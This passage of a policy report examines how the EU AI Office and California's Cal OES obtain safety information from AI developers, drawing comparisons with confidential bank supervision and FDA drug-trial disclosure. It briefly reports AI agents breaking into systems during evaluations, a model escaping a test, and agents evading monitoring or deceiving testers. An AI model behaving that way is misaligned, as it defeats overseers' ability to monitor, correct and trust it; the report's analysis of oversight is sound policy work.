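The Commission began with informal contact. On July 31, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already briefing it on their models' break-ins, an official said it would see whether to follow up "more formally", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, which must be too late, since Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on the requests on August 26.

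Mondaq describes two groups of recipients:

- Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how they monitor models already on the market.
- More than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training summary, and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office, received requests for that summary and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright rules.

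The figure may cover both groups, because Borak gives "more than 30" as the total number of companies across the United States, Europe and Asia.

The Commission did not name any of them at first. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had not written to every provider because it had already held close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This saves both sides effort, but outsiders can't tell whether a given company satisfied the Office informally or was answering a formal request.

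In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The news agency AWP noted that the Commission had previously declined to identify recipients. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary information insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which cites Euronews. The requests covered the same subjects as those in August, so the news may have concerned the earlier requests rather than a new round. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* links the requests to advice from the scientific panel, which met on October 9. It also calls them an investigation, although in November Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible later step.

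Virkkunen's remarks to journalists in Lisbon that month are the fullest public account of the answers. The companies had replied, and the AI Office was analyzing their replies. On November 6 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as required, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

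As of early December, the Commission appears not to have published the answers or any conclusions from them, so outsiders can't tell whether the confidential replies were candid. The second set of questions does show that the first set and the incident reports had left out something as basic as a total.

It is unclear whether the companies were legally required to answer the requests. Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. However, Mondaq treats requests to model providers under Article 91 as binding. Hardwareluxx reported that outsiders did not know which form the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic took. The difference has not mattered so far, because the companies answered.

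The more serious doubt is whether the Act covers the incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Several of the break-ins happened during evaluations. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree, and the companies might contest the point in court, according to Punto Informatico. If the lawyers are right, the Office would have trouble compelling evidence about models that companies use only internally, which outsiders know least about.

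### Getting hold of the models

In May 2026, before its powers applied, the European Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security weaknesses, but the Commission still had no access, although the UK AI Security Institute had already tested the model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier did not directly answer when asked whether it had requested access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

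Regnier said that once enforcement began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided by the start of June to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to its program for vetted users.

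The two sides then spent months negotiating terms. A US government directive barring foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 also forced Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide for a time. Washington lifted the restriction on June 30, but at first only approved American organizations got the model back, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A company may be unable to obey both an EU request for access and a US ban on granting it, and the AI Act cannot easily solve that problem.

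ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5 in September. It had received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Politico, reported that ENISA also had access to Google's leading models by October.

ENISA is not the AI Office, and it obtained Mythos 5 by agreement and only for defensive use. The Next Web therefore overstates the case when it presents this access as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act's system at work. Finding security flaws in a hospital's software with Mythos 5 is valuable, but it does not establish whether Anthropic's Model Report is accurate. ENISA also did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos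 5 it received. The configuration matters because a version with extra safeguards could look considerably safer than the one Anthropic's own staff use.

The Commission is building facilities to test models for different purposes. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are creating a secure platform with simulated environments, which Techzine says they should finish by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the platform as a source of know-how for operators in sectors such as energy, health and finance. In the same plan, the Commission promises a separate EU evaluation capacity to support the AI Office's regulatory work, but does not expect it to operate until 2027. The trade publication etailment, citing Heise, reported that the Commission wants test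 environments so that it does not have to rely on the companies' own statements.

When a model's weights are public, regulators can check what they are told by running the model themselves. LB.ua reports that the Joint Research Centre runs Chinese open-weight models on its own secure machines and did not negotiate special access with their developers.

### Who reads the filings

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply from Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web puts the team that began enforcement at 36, perhaps because it counted a narrower group. If 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, as the Code's drafters assumed, a unit of 40 has roughly three to eight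 people per company. That is probably enough to read every Model Report closely, but not to repeat many of the tests.

The Office is therefore buying outside help. In November, ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported that the Office had chosen two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. They will build evaluation tools, model new cyber risks and carry out technical assessments on demand. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened channels for whistleblowers, complainants and downstream providers. A start-up that suspects its supplier's documentation is wrong can now tell an official who can demand the full file.

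The UK AI Security Institute had hands-on experience of Mythos months before any EU body, but unlike the AI Office, it has no legal power to demand a model or a document. Its good relations with developers do not guarantee access. According to an insider cited by Techzine, it did not receive Mythos 5.1.

Cal OES is far larger than the AI Office, but hardly any of its work involves AI. The Governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Its responsibilities include wildfire and earthquake response, disaster grants and the emergency telephone system. Cal OES says its cybersecurity center runs the portal for the filings. Specialists in network attacks could probably understand a report of stolen model weights, but they may be less able to judge a company's claim that its model is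 not deceiving its testers.

California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, asked for $4.3 million for its enforcement duties under SB 53, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. The request included about $250,000 a year for consultants.

### What Cal OES has to review

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review critical safety incident reports from developers and allows it to review reports from members of the public. For internal-use summaries, section 22757.13, as published on Counsel Stack, requires only that Cal OES set up a way to submit them, restrict access and protect them from intruders. Cal OES could therefore leave a summary unread without violating that section.

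The agency may well read the summaries anyway, since it would have little reason to collect them otherwise. But its annual report would not show whether it does, because the report covers only incidents.

California could stop receiving even the incident reports. Cal OES may designate a federal rule as a substitute for SB 53's reporting requirements if the rule's standards are at least substantially equivalent, and the rule does not have to require reports to California. A developer could then satisfy SB 53 by reporting to the federal agency, and Cal OES could review those reports only if the agency shared them.

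### What only a regulator can do

A regulator with modest resources still has tools that outside readers lack. It can hire experts and show them the confidential file, compel a company to answer questions when the file is vague, and compare filings that competitors would not show each other.

Suppose two companies each report that their internal agents tried to evade monitoring about 40 times in six months, and a third company with similar agents reports no attempts. Each report might look reasonable by itself. An official who had all three would ask whether the third company has safer agents or weaker monitoring, and could demand its logs to find out. An academic reading the companies' public cards might never see any of these numbers.

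This reply works fairly well for the AI Office, provided the Office uses its powers. It works less well for Cal OES, which can hire experts and compare summaries but has no list of required contents to make the summaries comparable. One company might count attempts to evade monitoring while another describes them in a sentence, and Cal OES could ask for the missing number but not require it.

Even with better staffing, a regulator cannot compel a company to hand over information it doesn't have. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. The regulator then depends on someone else noticing, as Hugging Face did in July.

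## Does confidentiality make companies more candid? The case of bank supervision

The argument that confidentiality makes companies more candid applies to testing as well as reporting, because a company can avoid having bad results to hide by not running tests. The argument is that a bad finding harms a company less if only a supervisor sees it, so the company has less reason to avoid finding problems. It therefore looks harder, writes more down and reports more of what it wrote.

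In AI, METR has come closest to arguing that confidentiality makes companies more candid. It worries that pressure to publish could discourage self-examination. Charnock and colleagues argue for private reports mainly on grounds of trade secrets and security. Drug regulators also hold evidence that the public lacks, but bank regulators have argued most explicitly that confidentiality encourages frankness, and American law gives them the secrecy they want.

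### A test that might not happen

The figures in this example are invented. A test costs a company 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw is worth 10 to the company. The company must report any flaw it finds, and the report costs it 12 in lost customers and lawsuits if the public can read it, or 3 if only the regulator can.

With public reporting, the test is worth −1 + 0.2 × (10 − 12) = −1.4 to the company. With confidential reporting, it is worth −1 + 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the company runs the test only if the report will be confidential.

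Now add a penalty of 2 for visibly failing to test:

| | Test, public report | Test, confidential report | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1.4 | 0.4 | −2 |

With the penalty, the company tests under both rules, because losing 1.4 is better than losing 2. Confidentiality still saves the company money but no longer affects whether it tests. The candor argument therefore matters most for tests that are optional or that nobody can observe.

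Companies are required to do much of their AI testing but can choose how thorough to make it. The AI Office would notice if a Model Report contained no evaluations. It would be much less likely to notice that a company had spent two days trying to get a model to show a dangerous ability when two weeks might have succeeded.

The example also assumes that the company reports what it finds. If it could fix the flaw and say nothing, the test would be worth 1 under either rule, and the company would always run it. Whether it then reported the flaw would depend on the risk of getting caught. If concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed 30 to make a confidential report worthwhile, and 120 for a public one. Confidentiality therefore lowers the penalty needed to make the company report, but doesn't remove the need for enforcement.

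### What banks must keep secret

American supervisors must examine most banks on site at least once a year. They score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS), then give it an overall rating on the same scale.

These ratings are confidential supervisory information, as are examination reports, supervisory letters and warnings. Only a bank's top management receives its rating, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks*. A bank may not publish its examination report without the supervisor's permission, even if the report is favorable.

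When someone suing a bank demands examination material, regulators can invoke the bank examination privilege to withhold it. The privilege is qualified, meaning a judge can override it for a good enough reason, and it generally protects examiners' opinions rather than facts. Courts have justified confidentiality partly by the need for frank communication between bankers and examiners, according to a 2003 letter from the regulator of national banks, cited in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015). The paper also quotes Andrew Hove, then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), who told Congress in 1999 that banks need to know their information will stay in "the strictest confidence".

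Hove and the courts made a prediction about how bankers behave that few people have tested. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) notes that there is little research on the costs and benefits of publishing more examination material.

### Why publication might silence a bank

A bank with bad news has two reasons not to tell its supervisor. The supervisor may demand expensive changes, and investors may pull out if the supervisor publishes the news. Prescott argues in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008) that publication makes information harder for supervisors to collect because of this risk of losing investors. A healthy bank loses nothing by being open, so the problem arises when the supervisor most needs the information. Prescott and Slivinski restate the argument in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory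 Disclosure* (2009) and compare the supervisor to a police officer who protects a source.

Prescott also argues that secrecy works only if the law stops banks, as well as the supervisor, from publishing ratings. If the law let banks publish, those rated 1 would announce their rating. Investors would then assume that any silent bank had a 2 or worse, so the banks rated 2 would announce theirs, then the banks rated 3, until only the weakest were silent and everyone knew they were the weakest. Allowing banks to publish therefore has much the same effect as making the supervisor publish.

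Neither the EU nor California stops AI developers from publishing their own safety findings. By Prescott's reasoning, developers with good results would advertise them, and those with bad results would gain little from the regulator's silence. In practice, this would probably not work, because it requires results that outsiders can compare and companies cannot fake. Internal-use summaries have no required contents, let alone a score from 1 to 5. The lack of a common measure would then protect developers with bad results as much as the confidentiality rules do.

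A different objection, from CLS Blue Sky Blog, is that Prescott's model leaves out any benefit from publication, such as investors steering money away from risky banks. The model does include penalties for misleading supervisors, since banks have reasons to do so even when their disclosures stay confidential. If publication has such benefits, the blog argues, regulators should publish and raise the penalties for dishonesty. This is a reasonable answer if the penalties can be large enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law counts as a large developer.

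### When the supervisor's response reveals the secret

Prescott assumes that the supervisor's response to a bad finding also stays secret, but often it can't. If a supervisor makes a bank raise capital or limit its dividends, investors can see that something is wrong. Berlin models this problem and finds that a regulator has to refrain from acting against some weak banks to get the truth from them.

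A weak bank compares confessing with lying. Let *m* be the probability that the regulator's own checks expose a weak bank's lie, and *h* the probability that a bank believed to be healthy avoids a demand for more capital. A weak bank that lies avoids the demand with probability (1 − *m*) × *h*. It will lie unless confessing gives it at least the same chance.

If healthy banks always escape and the checks catch 90% of lies, the regulator must excuse 10% of the weak banks that confess, or 60% if the checks catch only 40%. Investors know this and charge banks more to borrow, which makes honesty even harder to obtain. Berlin concludes that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's own model is inaccurate.

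That conclusion weakens the case for confidentiality in AI. An order to restrict or recall a model would be at least as visible as a demand for capital, and regulators have only begun to build their own tests. But the result assumes that the regulator cannot impose very large punishments. If it could, Berlin writes, secrecy would always be the better policy because the regulator could secure honesty very easily.

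### Published stress tests

In 2009, during the financial crisis, supervisors tested whether the 19 largest American banks could survive a further severe economic shock, and they published the results for each bank. Banks without enough capital had to raise more, from the government if private investors would not provide it. Prescott and Slivinski defended secrecy for routine examinations but supported publication in this case. The test was meant to reassure investors, so they had to be able to see the results.

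Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, suggest that the exercise succeeded largely because it held supervisors to account. They had to announce beforehand what a bank needed in order to pass and what would happen if it failed. Europe's first comparable tests, in 2010, lacked that credibility.

Congress later required annual tests and the publication of their results. In 2013, the Federal Reserve published four projected capital ratios for each of 18 banks, along with projected losses by type of loan. The tests depend partly on data from the banks, so this record is evidence against the broad claim that supervision cannot work once results are public. It is weaker evidence about candor, because a published result does not show what a bank left out of its data. The government also chose which banks to test in 2009, which puts them in the second row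 of the table above, and its offer of capital limited the damage from a bad result.

Goldstein and Sapra identify four costs of publishing stress tests, and less frankness toward supervisors is not one of them:

- Banks may lose the chance to insure each other against losses.
- Managers may choose projects that look good on the next test over better long-term ones.
- Depositors may overreact to public news and start a run.
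- Traders may gather less information of their own, so supervisors learn less from market prices.

They still favor publication because they think it makes the financial system as a whole more stable. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests*, they would keep the test models secret so that banks cannot "study to the test", but publish detailed information about each bank's risks. An AI regulator could similarly keep the test questions secret and publish the scores.

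*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) analyzes the loss of insurance. In its model, a bank suffers extra damage if its assets fall below a value of 1. For example, three banks might have assets worth 1.4, 0.9 and 0.8 (again, invented numbers). If nobody knows which is which, they can agree to pool their risks, and the average of about 1.03 keeps all three safe. If the regulator publishes each value, nobody will insure the two weak banks, so in normal times it is best to publish nothing.

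In a crisis the values might be 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The average is below 1, so pooling no longer saves every bank and the insurance market breaks down. The regulator can restore the market by announcing that the first two banks average exactly 1, without revealing which is stronger. Partial disclosure is then better than disclosing nothing or everything.

The model has little bearing on AI because developers do not insure each other against discovering that an AI system is dangerous. Publishing one company's result would therefore not destroy any such arrangement.

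Goldstein and Sapra's argument about trade secrets is more relevant. They mostly set aside the objection that publication helps competitors, because what one firm loses its rivals gain, and a regulator should care about the total. If that held for AI, it would considerably weaken the commercial case for confidentiality. Sam McCandlish's defense of Anthropic's redactions is in effect a reply, because if helping rivals makes everyone develop dangerous models faster, the rivals' gain does not benefit society.

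### What changed when enforcement orders became public

The most direct evidence on secrecy in banking comes from a law passed in August 1989, during a wave of savings and loan failures. American regulators had been able to issue enforcement orders since 1966, typically telling a troubled bank to raise capital or fix its lending. The 1989 law required them to publish these orders. Banks had opposed publication when the FDIC proposed it in 1985, citing the danger of runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters were in favor.

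In *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019) compared orders from before and after the change. They identified the earlier, secret orders from the documents that terminated them, which had to be public if issued after 1989. This method misses orders that ended before the law took effect, so they limited the earlier period to four years. They found 193 of these termination documents in their main database.

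In that draft, regulators were five times more likely to issue an order once orders were public. They also relied more on public signs of trouble. A bank with many bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with few (at the 25th) when orders were secret, and 1.81 times as likely when they were public. Deposits at banks under orders fell by 3.2% to 7% relative to the secret period, while the banks' capital and asset quality improved.

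A 2020 draft added orders from 1983 and 1984 that the researchers found in the National Archives. Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, a roundup of several studies, summarizes the draft's results. Published orders were 46% longer and contained more boilerplate. Banks that received them were 36% to 45% more likely to fail, and failed nearly nine months sooner. The ratios for bad loans also shifted, to 1.48 before and 1.75 after, so the direction of that effect is more reliable than its size. The final version, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, keeps the main findings that regulators acted more often, acted sooner and relied more on public signals.

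These findings support both sides. Publication made regulators more active, as advocates of openness would expect. The loss of deposits shows that the banks' fear of publicity was reasonable, and the candor argument depends on that fear.

The study does not measure whether banks told examiners less. Regulators' greater reliance on public signals might mean that banks were giving them less private information. It might equally mean that regulators wanted reasons they could defend in public, which fits the researchers' emphasis on reputation. The 1989 law also came during a banking crisis, but the researchers' results held when they tested for the crisis and for competition from savings institutions. Finally, the law made only the orders public, which regulators issue as a last resort, and the examination reports behind them stayed secret.

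Publishing enforcement orders does not guarantee that a regulator will be active. National Mortgage News' *Enforcement is down under Trump* reports that federal enforcement actions against banks fell from 116 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. But because the orders are public, a consulting firm could count them and experts could debate the decline. Nobody outside government could do this with supervisory warnings, because they are confidential.

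### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of the bank, along with more than two dozen confidential documents. The Fed said in the *Preface* (2023) that the events were exceptional enough to justify releasing material it normally keeps secret.

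The documents show that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings on safety and soundness when it failed, three times the average for its peers. Fifteen of them dated from 2021 or earlier. On November 2, 2021, supervisors issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back. These included problems with its emergency funding plan and the design of its internal stress tests. Sixteen months later, the bank had only partly fixed the funding plan.

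The evidence on the bank's candor is mixed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the bank ran internal liquidity tests and failed them, and the shortfalls probably warranted a stronger message from supervisors in 2022. So the bank was looking for problems, as the candor argument predicts. But despite years of confidential supervision, it also changed its own assumptions to reduce its measured risks, and its managers did not give the full board adequate information.

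Supervisors were slow to act on what they knew. They saw weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no finding about them until November 2022. They were still preparing to lower the related rating when the bank failed. Staff described pressure to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. In 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding (an informal step, milder than an enforcement order) about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. As late as 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision, Federal Reserve staff in Washington praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising the bank, and outsiders did not have the documents they needed to dispute that assessment.

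CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm if they had known much more about the bank's positions and uninsured deposits. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) gives a reason to doubt that publication would have helped, arguing that examiners concentrated on processes and immaterial risks instead of the risks that destroyed the bank.

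The list of open findings partly supports the testimony. Thirteen of the 31 concern technology, data or information security and only one names interest-rate risk, so a depositor reading the list would have learned more about the bank's information security than about the risk in its bonds. But six findings concern liquidity, and those would surely have interested large depositors. Publishing those six in November 2021 would have given the bank time to fix its problems before interest rates rose, or it might have caused the run sixteen months early.

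As vice chairman of the FDIC, Thomas Hoenig proposed a middle option in which large banks would disclose significant examination findings together with management's explanation, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Under that rule, depositors could have learned of a weakness and what the bank was doing about it at the same time.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bank supervisors and AI regulators both depend on companies for information that they can't easily gather themselves, and banks and AI developers can both lose customers over an unfavorable report. But three features of banking make confidentiality easier to defend there than in AI.

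Bank supervisors keep offices at the headquarters of large banks all year, read internal reports and meet managers regularly. Banks get confidentiality in exchange for this close inspection, and a banker who shades the truth does so to people who can see the bank's records. AI developers get confidentiality without resident inspectors. The nearest equivalent is the six METR researchers with employee-level access at Anthropic, who have that access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

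Confidentiality also helps protect banks from runs. A depositor who hears that others are withdrawing their money has good reason to do the same, so a report of weakness can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. A developer's customers might cancel their subscriptions after a bad safety report, but one cancellation does not make the model worse for everyone else. The closest parallel in AI is a working jailbreak, and the reason to keep it secret ends once the company fixes it. That reason does not apply to a finding that a model deceived its testers, unless the details would help someone exploit the weakness.

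Banking also has settled standards. Banks publish quarterly accounts, so the confidential file adds to a large public record. Examiners use common rating scales and compare large banks by running the same examination at several of them. If a banker tells an examiner that liquidity is fine, the examiner can check that against figures other banks also report. But an official who reads that an AI developer's internal agents "rarely" evade monitoring first has to ask what the company counted.

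## What happened when drug regulators held evidence the public lacked?

Bank examination reports almost never become public, so researchers can rarely compare what a bank told its examiners with what it told the public. They have made this comparison several times for drugs, because companies report the same clinical trials to regulators and in medical journals, and outsiders have obtained enough of the regulators' files.

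### What companies file with the FDA

A company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. Its new drug application (NDA) generally contains a summary, five or six technical sections, tables of patient data, case report forms, samples of the drug and the proposed label, according to *Content and format of an NDA* in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR).

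The FDA learns about a drug's trials well before it receives the company's application, because companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in support of one (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*). Each trial's protocol must set out in advance how researchers will collect and analyze the data, including the primary outcome, which is the main result used to judge whether the trial succeeded. The company later reports its results using those methods and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyze. The company therefore can't drop a failed trial from the FDA's record or switch to a more favorable outcome after seeing the results.

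eCFR's *Policy on disclosure of Food and Drug Administration records* commits the agency to "the fullest possible disclosure", with exceptions for personal privacy, trade secrets, confidential commercial or financial information, and frank internal deliberation. The frankness in question is that of officials talking to each other, not of companies talking to officials. Trade secrets include the manufacturing process, and confidential commercial information includes production and sales figures. For decades the FDA also treated the results of safety and effectiveness tests as exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, according to Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*.

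The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) bars the FDA from releasing data from a drug application before approval, although the commissioner may disclose a summary, for example for a public meeting of advisers. After approval, the FDA publishes the label and its own medical and statistical reviews of the trials. It does not routinely publish the company's full study reports, which can run to thousands of pages.

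Even the reviews have had gaps. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008), Kirsch and colleagues asked the FDA for everything it could release on six antidepressants. The material lacked the average improvement for nine sound trials in which the drug had not significantly beaten placebo. The researchers found four of the nine on a website where GlaxoSmithKline posts its trials, as it agreed to do in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over its antidepressant Paxil.

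### The missing antidepressant trials

Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues collected the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they could not find one.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgment | No article found |
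|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who had read all of these articles would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. The FDA considered only 51% of the trials positive.

The 11 articles in the fourth column are the most troubling. In each of these trials, the drug failed on the primary outcome, and the article presented a different, positive result as if it had been the primary one. Nine of the articles omitted the failed outcome, and two gave it less prominence. Nobody could have detected the switch from the article alone. A later study of 105 depression trials, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, similarly found ten negative trials that were reported as positive when published.

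Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger than they were. Turner and his colleagues calculated an effect size for each trial, the difference between average results on the drug and on placebo divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' results vary). The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. If the standard deviation on a depression scale were 8 points (an invented figure), the drugs would beat placebo by about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 in the journals.

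The inflated effect sizes mislead researchers as well as doctors. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a team that planned for 0.41 when the true effect size was 0.31 would need about 75% more patients than it had recruited.

The findings have limits. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials for each drug, all 12 drugs beat placebo, so the FDA had not approved useless drugs. The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them. They also counted a trial as unpublished if its results appeared only in an article covering several trials. The problem extends beyond depression, though. *Reporting bias in medical research* lists examples from 40 conditions and around 50 treatments.

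The reviews of the four newest drugs were on the FDA's website, and the team got the other eight from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Official secrecy was therefore not the whole problem, because anyone persistent enough could have found the reviews, matched them to the journal articles and compared the outcomes one by one to correct the published record. Few people did, and the median approval date for these drugs was August 1996, more than eleven years before the study appeared.

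### Tamiflu

In the Tamiflu dispute, outsiders had much more trouble getting the documents. Tamiflu (oseltamivir) is an influenza drug made by Roche. By 2009 the United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth, expecting it to prevent complications and hospital admissions in a pandemic. Doshi and colleagues trace most, and perhaps all, of the official claims about these benefits to a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues. The article pooled ten Roche trials and reported that the drug reduced hospital admissions by 59%, and lung and airway infections that led to antibiotic treatment by 55%. Roche had paid for the analysis and employed some of its authors.

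The FDA knew about the same trials and was more cautious. It required the label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial infections, and in 2000 it told Roche that promotional claims of a 45% reduction in secondary infections were "false or misleading" (Jefferson and Doshi, 2014, *Multisystem failure*). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which had only partial reports, reached the opposite conclusion, as did the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The FDA never publicly challenged the CDC's claims.

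Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, also accepted the published result at first. In 2009 a reader pointed out to its reviewers that only two of the ten pooled trials had been published. The reviewers asked the article's authors for the data, who referred them to Roche.

Roche offered access under a contract that would have required the reviewers to keep both the data and the contract secret. They refused because the purpose of their work was to publish what they found. In December 2009 Roche promised full study reports "within the coming days" and then supplied 3,195 pages that included no complete reports. Over the next two years it justified not sending the rest by citing patient confidentiality and intellectual property, questioning the reviewers' independence, and telling them they already had all the detail they needed.

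In April 2011, Roche told people requesting the evidence that reviewing detailed information was the role of regulators. It was using the regulators' access as a reason to refuse everyone else. Adding confidential filings to public disclosure could therefore give companies a reason to withhold information from the public.

The argument was also weaker than it sounded, because one of the main regulators did not have the evidence. The reviewers made a freedom of information request to the EMA and received more than 20,000 pages from 16 study reports, all but one incomplete. The agency had no full report for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked for one. It was legally entitled to ask (Medical Xpress, 2012). The AI Office could end up in the same position with technical documentation, which companies have to supply only on request.

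The full reports came out in 2013, after a long campaign by the reviewers and the medical journal *BMJ*. GlaxoSmithKline sent 30 reports on zanamivir, a similar drug, and Roche then released 77 on Tamiflu.

### What the full reports changed

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), a new Cochrane review, used these reports instead of journal articles. In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions.

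The result for pneumonia was less clear. About one fewer adult per hundred treated reported it, but none of the trials had defined pneumonia, and the benefit was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The reviewers concluded that they could not determine from the trials whether the drug reduces complications. They also found more nausea and vomiting among treated adults, and more psychiatric events among people taking the drug to prevent influenza. The 2003 article had not reported the risk of harms.

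Not everyone accepted the review. A later analysis, funded by a Roche grant, found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms by about a day in patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, but found no benefit in patients with other illnesses. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, the Cochrane group had analyzed all the trial patients together, whether or not they had influenza. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine reports that the CDC kept recommending the drugs.

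*Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) looked only at patients with confirmed infections in 15 trials, eight of them known from the released Roche reports. It found no significant reduction in hospital admissions overall (relative risk 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.29), but in the industry-sponsored trials alone the risk fell by half. The 2003 result therefore had some basis in the trial data. The 2003 result may partly reflect how Roche confirmed infections, because the company counted a rise in antibodies as proof and there is evidence that Tamiflu suppresses that rise. Some treated patients who had influenza and went to hospital could therefore have been left out of the count. Researchers could investigate this only once they had the reports.

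Full study reports contain much more information than the other documents outsiders normally see. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that IQWiG, the German institute that assesses drugs, checked documents against 12 items a reader needs to judge a trial. The institute found that full study reports covered 90% of the items completely, compared with 51% for public registry entries and 46% for journal articles.

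### Registration, results and Policy 0070

The first reforms aimed to keep trials from disappearing from the public record. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that it would accept only trials that researchers had registered publicly in advance. The registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005. In 2007 Congress required many trials to be registered and added a public database of basic results.

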